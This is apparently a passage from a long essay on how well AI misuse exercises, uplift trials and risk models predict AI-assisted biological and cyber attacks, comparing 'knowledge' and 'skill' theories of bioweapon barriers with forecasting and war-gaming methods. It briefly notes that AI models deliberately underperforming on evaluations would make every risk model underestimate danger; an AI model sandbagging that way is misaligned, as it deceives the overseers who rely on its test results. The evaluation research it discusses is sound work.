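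The absence of an AI-assisted catastrophe so far, which some people find reassuring, is weak evidence that such catastrophes are rare. The rule of three, which earlier gave a limit for harmless prompts, also works for years. If nothing has happened in T years, the highest yearly rate still reasonably compatible with this is about 3/T. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, so the limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. It was already reasonable to believe that the rate was lower than that without the four years of data.

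The four years without such an attack are also weak evidence about whether AI has increased the danger. Suppose one person thinks such attacks happen once in 50 years on average, and another thinks AI has raised the rate to once in 10. The chance of four years without an attack is 92 percent under the lower rate (e^(−4/50)) and 67 percent under the higher one (e^(−4/10)). Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 42 percent chance. For most of those years, the available models were also much weaker than the ones companies sell now.

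### Forecasts that could be scored

Psychologists test whether an entrance exam has predictive validity by comparing applicants' marks with their later performance. Almost no misuse exercises have been tested this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how systems behave in real use, and mentions error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones.

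*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the closest existing method. A developer takes anonymised conversations that people had with its earlier models, cuts each one off before a reply, and has the new model write that reply. The developer uses the share of bad replies to forecast how the model will behave after release, and can later check the forecast against the model's actual behaviour. The developer doesn't need to invent scenarios, because users have already supplied them. Outside researchers can do something similar with public collections of conversations, though these are less representative than a company's own records.

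The method forecasts a model's replies rather than attacks, so it covers only a small part of the chain of events from a request to an attack. It also assumes that the next model's users will resemble the last one's. If a new model is good enough at biology to attract a state laboratory for the first time, no earlier conversation will contain that laboratory's requests.

Public statements about misuse are usually too vague to score. Anthropic predicted that cyber capabilities would continue to develop, but gave no number or date. In a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expected the next year to bring a sudden advance in AI's biological abilities, and "potentially" another disruption like the Hugging Face break-in or a large bioweapon incident. But he gave no probabilities, so the "potentially" part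 of his forecast can't be proved wrong.

In a proper test, forecasters would read the exercise results before a model's release and write down the probability of events that a third party could later confirm. Each question should specify Goldstein and Sastry's three factors. One question might be whether, by the end of 2027, at least two governments will confirm that criminals without state backing (the actor) used this model to break into a hospital's network (the application) in five or more separate incidents (the frequency). As with scenarios, the forecasters would have to register all their questions in advance.

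A standard way to grade the answers is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

A good score wouldn't by itself show that the exercise had helped, because a sensible person who had never seen its results might have done as well. The test therefore needs a second panel that answers the same questions without seeing the results. Suppose the events happen 30 percent of the time, the panel with the results always says 30 percent, and the other panel always says 10 percent. The first panel's score is better by 0.04 on average, but the gap varies so much from question to question that researchers would need about 165 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the second panel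 says 20 percent, they would need about 660.

Forecasters' poor record is a reason to run this test before trusting them. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half the forecasts were right. Experts have also been too cautious, for instance when they badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a set of mathematics problems.

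A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If an exercise suggests that a model will help people attack hospitals, the company may strengthen its safeguards, and the forecast will look wrong because it helped prevent the attacks. Counting attempts as well as successful attacks would partly solve this. The blocked chikungunya application would then count, although Claude gave no help with it. Companies would have to report blocked attempts to an independent body using common definitions. They would also have to report changes in their monitoring, since better detection makes misuse appear to rise.

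Fraud and hacking are common enough that forecasters could be tested on hundreds of questions about them within a few years. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so trust in forecasts about them would have to rest on the same forecasters' record on more common crimes. But someone who is good at predicting which models thieves will use may have no special insight into what a cult or a military laboratory will do.

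## Whether exercises can test a general theory of risk

Few biological attacks have occurred, so forecasters can't learn much from the record and need a theory of what stops most would-be attackers now. A correct theory would be far more useful than another result about one chatbot, because it would apply to groups, models and weapons that no exercise has included. Two theories dominate the discussion of AI and biological weapons, and supporters of each cite exercises as evidence.

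### Two theories of what holds attackers back

According to the knowledge theory, most would-be attackers lack information and expert advice. AI systems can supply both, so more people become able to carry out an attack as the systems improve and spread. Harvard's Belfer Center calls these lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. It says language models can help users troubleshoot their work and can substitute for some tacit knowledge, the skills people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their trial with novices that more and more people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt an attack.

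Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments are wrong to assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They cite, among other evidence, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and then built a bomb.

The skill theory holds that information was never the main obstacle. Its best-known advocate, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, drew on the American, Soviet, South African and Aum Shinrikyo programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012). She argued that success depends on how people organise and manage the work, and that secret programmes do worse because secrecy stops people from learning from each other. Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends the argument to AI, which she says provides more instructions but not the skill to carry them out.

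Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three further years of testing, and the result differed from the original weapon.

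Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it so unconscious that they can pass it on without either person noticing. Teams have communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations also have working habits that help or hinder learning. If she is right, a chatbot that contained everything any single expert could write down would still lack much of what a weapons programme needs.

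Both theories could be wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. If so, the knowledge theory would overestimate the risk from beginners, and the skill theory would underestimate the risk from people with a little training.

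### What each theory predicts

Neither theory comes with numbers, but each has fairly clear implications for the kinds of exercise that people run or could run.

| Exercise | Prediction of the knowledge theory | Prediction of the skill theory |
|---|---|---|
| Novices answer biology questions | AI helps a lot | AI helps a lot |
| Teams write attack plans | AI helps | AI may help, since a plan consists of words |
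| Novices do laboratory work | AI helps a lot | AI helps little |
| Novices work beside an expert | Little gain beyond what AI gives | A large gain beyond what AI gives |
| One team takes over another's process | AI greatly shortens the delay | The delay stays long unless people from the old team come too |

The most common exercises are in the top two rows, where the predictions hardly differ. Laboratory trials are much better, but comparing AI with the internet still can't settle the question. If AI fails to help, the necessary skill might be impossible to put into words, or the AI might have given wrong information. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which is a failure of explicit information.

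A trial with four groups could separate these explanations. One group would have only the internet. The others would also have an AI system, a biologist who answers questions only in writing, or a biologist who works beside them. These invented success rates show what each explanation would lead one to expect:

| Help besides the internet | Knowledge theory | Skill theory | Words are enough, but this AI is poor |
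|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI system | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Biologist, in writing only | 45% | 20% | 45% |
| Biologist, in person | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The skill theory and the poor-AI explanation predict the same results in the first two rows, which are all that existing trials have measured. They predict different results for the biologist who only writes. Detecting a rise from 20 to 45 percent with 80 percent power takes about 51 people per group, or a little over 200 in all. But the test requires a task that one in five people can complete with the internet alone, which is about three times the completion rate for the full sequence of tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial.

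Some tests are designed in a way that assumes an answer to the dispute. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports scores on a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". A person could answer the tacit knowledge questions only by tracking down the researchers behind a paper or knowing people in the field. All the models scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that colleagues can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says this is only one form of it. The test covers only the form that can be put into words, so even a perfect score would be compatible with her theory.

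### Results that both theories expect

Likelihood ratios apply to theories as well as to models. Here the ratio is the chance of a result under the knowledge theory divided by its chance under the skill theory. Suppose a reader first considers the theories equally likely, then learns that novices with AI answered biology questions far more accurately than novices without it. If the result had a 95 percent chance under each theory, the ratio would be 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the reader should still consider the theories equally likely, however large or well run the study was. If the reader thought the result had only an 80 percent chance under the skill theory, because novices might believe the model's mistakes, the ratio would be about 1.2, and the probability of the knowledge theory would rise from 50 to 54 percent.

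Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is more informative, but how strongly it counts against the knowledge theory depends on how much help that theory predicts. In the main outcome, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the full sequence. These counts are about 2.4 times more probable if AI makes no difference, as the skill theory predicts, than if it doubles the odds of success. This calculation gives each hypothesis whichever internet-only success rate fits the data best. A reader who began at 50 percent should then put the skill theory at about 70 percent. If the knowledge theory predicts that AI triples the odds, the ratio is about 6 and the reader should put the skill theory at 86 percent. If it predicts only "some help", the result is barely evidence against it.

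The same trial contains evidence for the knowledge theory. When participants tried to grow human cells, 53 of 77 succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Those counts are about 4 times more probable if AI doubles the odds of success than if it makes no difference. This ratio can't be multiplied by the one for the main sequence, because growing cells was part of that sequence and the same people did both. But a reader who knew only one of the two results could easily favour either theory, depending on which result it was.

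Neither theory easily explains the success rate without AI. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, skills that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say that participants did much better than expected, which challenges the assumption that this tacit knowledge would make the task hard. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, so people could apparently learn enough of the skill without a mentor or a chatbot.

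### Why a failed prediction can leave a theory standing

No theory predicts the result of an exercise without auxiliary assumptions. The knowledge theory predicts that AI will help in a laboratory only if we also assume that the participants use it competently, the models are good enough, and the task is easy enough for some people to finish. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

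A calculation shows how the blame should be divided. Suppose the theory has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of three auxiliary assumptions independently has an 80 percent chance. All three hold with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If the theory and all the assumptions are true, the predicted result is certain. Otherwise it happens 20 percent of the time for other reasons. Then:

chance of failure if the theory is true = (1 − 0.512) × 0.8 = 0.39

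chance of failure if the theory is false = 0.8

probability of the theory after a failure = 0.39/(0.39 + 0.8) = 33%

The probability that each assumption is false rises from 20 to 27 percent. If the researchers had first tested the assumptions and become 95 percent confident in each, the same failure would have lowered the theory's probability to about 12 percent. Pilot studies and positive controls are therefore as important for testing a theory as the exercise itself.

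When a prediction fails, people can always defend the theory by blaming another assumption. RAND's explanations for its null result, such as poor imitation of attackers, were of this kind. Such an explanation may be correct, and a good way to test it is to derive a new prediction from it. If Hong and colleagues' participants gained little because they didn't know how to use the models, people with much more training should gain more. If they don't, anyone who blamed the training should count that against the theory.

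Supporters of the skill theory could reasonably say that growing cells turned out to be easy because someone else had equipped the laboratory and YouTube had videos of the technique, but they too should then name in advance the tasks they expect to stay hard. In Hong and colleagues' trial, completion fell furthest short of expectations in assembling DNA and producing a virus. Assembling DNA depended heavily on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials, and a competent adviser could have explained much of that in writing. This looks like a problem for a simple version of the skill theory, though the comparison between tasks is weak because Hong and colleagues released the tasks at different times, let participants choose which to attempt, and made some conditional on success in others.

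### What war-gamers concluded

Military researchers have argued about whether exercises can test a theory for longer than AI researchers have. In *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), Yuna Huh Wong of RAND says a war game can't prove a theory, because it leaves out too much of reality and the same players might produce a different result next time for reasons nobody fully understands. But she thinks a game can count against a theory if a good scenario and a believable series of events lead to a result that should not happen if the theory is true. Even then, much depends on the rules and on how well people played.

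Wong also sees a benefit in designing the exercise, because turning an abstract theory into roles, rules and time limits forces designers to say what the theory means. A designer testing the skill theory, for example, would have to decide how long a team must work together before it has communal knowledge, and how many members can leave before the team loses it.

Murphy (2017), then a US Air Force officer, argues in *Wargames & the Scientific Method* that war games can test hypotheses, contrary to the common view. Some critics object that separate games differ too much to compare, and that players do things they would never do in a war. Murphy replies that the first objection would also rule out case studies and the second would rule out many psychology experiments. He thinks a game provides evidence for or against a hypothesis, to be weighed with all the other evidence, and that one anomaly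 seldom overturns a theory, although many together can.

Murphy is right that evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio measures support and refutation in the same way. A game can support a theory if the theory predicted something that rival theories implied was unlikely. But Wong's warning applies to most actual exercises, because designers rarely look for such a prediction before they start.

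Wong's definition of a war game requires at least two opposing sides with an equal chance to affect the outcome, and she classes an exercise that mostly examines one side's own processes as planning. By this definition, many misuse exercises aren't war games. In RAND's biological study, for example, nobody played the police or a suspicious supplier. An exercise in which nobody is looking for the attackers can't test the skill theory's claim that the need to hide makes a secret programme worse at learning.

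Political scientists have become more willing to use games in research. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue that games are useful for studying rare events and decisions that leave little evidence. Researchers can run their own games or reanalyse old ones from archives, both to develop and to test theories, provided they deal with problems of recruitment, bias and generalisation. Games suit questions about how a group would divide its work, whom it would trust, or when it would give up, but finding out whether a novice's cells would survive requires a laboratory.

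### Games with treatments and controls

In an experimental game, researchers run the same scenario many times and randomly vary one feature. RAND's study of attack planning varied the planners' tools in this way. A test of the skill theory would also vary how the teams are organised. Half the teams could talk freely, while the other half would work in separate cells that exchange only written notes, as a secret programme might. Half the teams in each group would have AI.

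The interesting result would be the interaction, the difference between how much AI helps the separated teams and how much it helps the open ones. AI should help the separated teams more if it can replace what people normally learn from colleagues. Otherwise, those teams should remain behind with or without it.

Interactions are expensive to measure. With N teams divided equally among the four conditions, and variance σ² between teams in the same condition:

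variance of the average effect of AI = 4σ²/N

variance of the interaction = 16σ²/N

Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many teams as detecting an average effect of the same size. If scores varied between teams as much as they did in RAND's study, an exercise would need about 50 teams of three to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 1.4 points on the study's nine-point scale. RAND's main comparison had 12 teams. A 50-team exercise is possible, but it would be expensive and would still test only written plans.

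### Sponsors who know what they want to find

Randomisation doesn't help if the organisers have built the desired answer into the game. Wong says that organisations sponsoring games to test their own ideas don't usually invite opponents of those ideas and feel pressure to declare the game a success. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) lists the ways military games go wrong. In an appendix, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes sponsors who settle the results beforehand, hold a discussion with hand-picked participants, and report it as a game. He also describes the "hand wave", in which umpires allow something that nobody has shown to be possible. This can be legitimate in a game about future technology, but only if someone records the assumption.

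Misuse exercises assume many steps instead of testing them. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They say so clearly and warn against concluding that participants could have completed a whole project. The success rate can mislead readers when someone later cites it without mentioning what was left out.

Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, consider games that deceive decision-makers, either because someone is dishonest or because someone sincerely believes they already know the answer. They point to three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. They say all three are present in war-gaming, but stress that this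 doesn't prove anyone has cheated. The same conditions seem likely when a company tests its own model shortly before launch.

Their remedies include an independent review board and a rule that sponsors may play the enemy but may not play their own side or judge the outcome. Copying this rule directly would be a mistake for AI companies, because a company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by having its own staff play the attackers and not try very hard. A better rule would keep the sponsor's staff out of every role that could bring about the outcome the sponsor would prefer.

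The preferred outcome also varies. A developer may want to find that its model is harmless, while an organisation that raises money to prevent biological attacks may want to find the opposite. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, both funded Hong and colleagues' trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it. This arrangement, together with the advance registration and blind scoring, is a good model for other exercises, especially since the researchers can't run the same eight weeks again if someone doubts the result.

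### What one case can do for a theory

Murphy compares exercises with case studies, but social scientists disagree about what a case study can establish. Four of their arguments apply to misuse exercises.

The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in the 1970s that some cases are crucial for a theory. A theory gains strong support if it succeeds in a "least likely" case, where conditions are very unfavourable, and is badly damaged if it fails in a "most likely" case, where conditions are so favourable that it should succeed if it succeeds anywhere. Hong and colleagues' trial comes close to a most likely case for the knowledge theory. Participants had a working laboratory, the right materials in the inventory, eight weeks, unlimited attempts and models with their safety filters off. If AI had clearly failed to help them, it would be hard to believe that it helps amateurs in a garage. But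 the estimate was too imprecise to count as a clear failure, and newer models would make conditions even more favourable.

The Norwegian bomb-maker described by Brent and McKelvey looks like a least likely case for the view that written instructions are enough, because the practical work was difficult and he still succeeded. His success refutes the claim that complex chemistry requires specialist training. It is weaker evidence against the skill theory, which concerns living organisms and the coordination of a whole programme. The choice of case also favours success, because people who try to build a bomb from instructions and fail seldom become well known.

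Robert Yin's textbook *Case Study Research* distinguishes statistical generalisation, which goes from a sample to its population, from analytic generalisation, which goes from a case to a theory. Analytic generalisation gets stronger when further cases match the theory's predictions, including cases where the theory predicts a different result. By this standard, RAND's four vignettes need not be a random sample of terrorists, but RAND didn't choose them to produce contrasting predictions either.

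A designer following Yin could write one vignette about skilled laboratory workers who know little about weapons, and another about well-read attackers who have never worked in a laboratory. Under both theories, AI could help the laboratory workers. The skill theory also predicts that the well-read attackers will remain stuck even with AI, which could prove false. Testing this would require some practical work, because a written plan might hide the attackers' lack of skill.

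Bent Flyvbjerg's 2006 essay on misunderstandings about case-study research defends learning from a single case. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, and a detailed example can teach things that an average would hide. In the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This refuted a general claim that someone could have held before April 2026, that no AI system could complete a long attack on a network without a human expert directing each stage, at least for a network with no active defenders. It did not refute the more moderate claim that human experts still matter for most attacks, because that claim allows exceptions. The skill theory also allows exceptions, since it says that novices usually fail.

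In 1991 the sociologist Stanley Lieberson published an objection that applies to moderate claims like these. He argued that explanations based on comparing a few cases work only if causes are deterministic, don't combine, and are measured without error. For example, if two drunk drivers run a red light and only one meets another car and crashes, someone comparing the two cases would blame the other car and conclude that drink had nothing to do with the crash.

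His objection applies strongly to the extra cells in RAND's third vignette. RAND's researchers credited the biology in the best team's plan to careful reading, but comparing three teams can't establish this. Suppose careful reading raises a team's chance of a good plan from 30 to 50 percent, and researchers compare one team that reads carefully with one that doesn't. In 35 percent of such comparisons, only the careful team will succeed (0.5 × 0.7), and in 15 percent, only the other team will (0.5 × 0.3). In the remaining half, both will succeed or both will fail. A single comparison would therefore miss or reverse the real effect in 65 percent of cases.

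Lieberson's argument is decisive against explaining one team's success by comparing it with two others. It is much weaker against Flyvbjerg's use of a single case, which needs no comparison because one exception is enough to refute a universal claim. The theories of AI misuse that people defend are about what usually happens, so testing them will mostly require many cases.

### Risk models that use exercise results

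A quantitative risk model makes a theory specific by putting a number on every step from an attacker's first attempt to the final harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions a set of estimates of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if a hypothetical trial showed that AI increased the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Such estimates depend on the modeller's beliefs about all the other steps as well as on the trial result.

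*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports tentative results from nine models of cyberattacks. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The models showed no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. These results only show what the experts' estimates imply, so they are not evidence that AI increases cyber risk.

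Putting a measured number into a model doesn't validate the model's structure either. Suppose 40 percent of attackers get through the planning stage without AI, and 10 percent of those succeed in the laboratory. A good trial finds that AI raises the planning figure to 80 percent. One modeller assumes that the additional attackers are as skilled as the original ones. Another assumes that people who needed AI to make a plan have a 1 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory.

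| Assumption | Chance that an attacker gets through both stages |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 × 0.10 = 4.0% |
| AI, and the additional attackers are equally skilled | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8.0% |
| AI, and the additional attackers lack skill | (0.40 × 0.10) + (0.40 × 0.01) = 4.4% |

Both modellers used the same trial correctly, but one reports that AI doubles the risk and the other that it raises the risk by a tenth. Their results differ because one assumed the knowledge theory and the other the skill theory. Under the published methodology, experts estimate the probability that an attacker completes each step, given that the attacker completed the earlier ones. This lets them allow for a lack of skill, but their estimates will then depend on which theory they believe.

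A risk model can also inherit errors from the tests behind it. The methodology assumes that the evaluations are accurate and that attackers can succeed only by the routes in the risk model. It acknowledges that weak elicitation, or AI models that deliberately do badly, would lead to underestimates in every risk model at once. Comparing several experts or risk models won't necessarily expose such errors, because they may all share them.

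Outdated assumptions can remain in a complicated model for years. Rubel recalls that air commanders in a student war game kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the computer simulation gave aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night, a figure that apparently dated from before night-vision equipment. They found the error because the players knew from experience that the results were wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

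To test a risk model, researchers have to compare its predictions with results that were not used to build it. If experts read Hong and colleagues' trial before estimating the laboratory step, the model's agreement with that trial is no evidence in its favour. The methodology's developers say they want to register predictions for future uplift studies in cyber security. They also say that real-world data could contradict one of their models, which predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve nearly all the hacking tasks in the BountyBench benchmark. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, they would treat this as significant evidence against the model.

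Even these tests have auxiliary assumptions. Attackers' and defenders' tools improve at the same time, so a rise in ransomware might have another cause, and a flat trend might hide an increase in criminals' abilities. Uplift trials avoid much of this confusion because researchers control who gets the AI. The developers note that the lack of recent biological attacks gives only an upper limit on the risk. The best available test for biology would be a trial with the four groups described earlier. Before it began, supporters of the knowledge theory and the skill theory would each have to register the success rates they expected.
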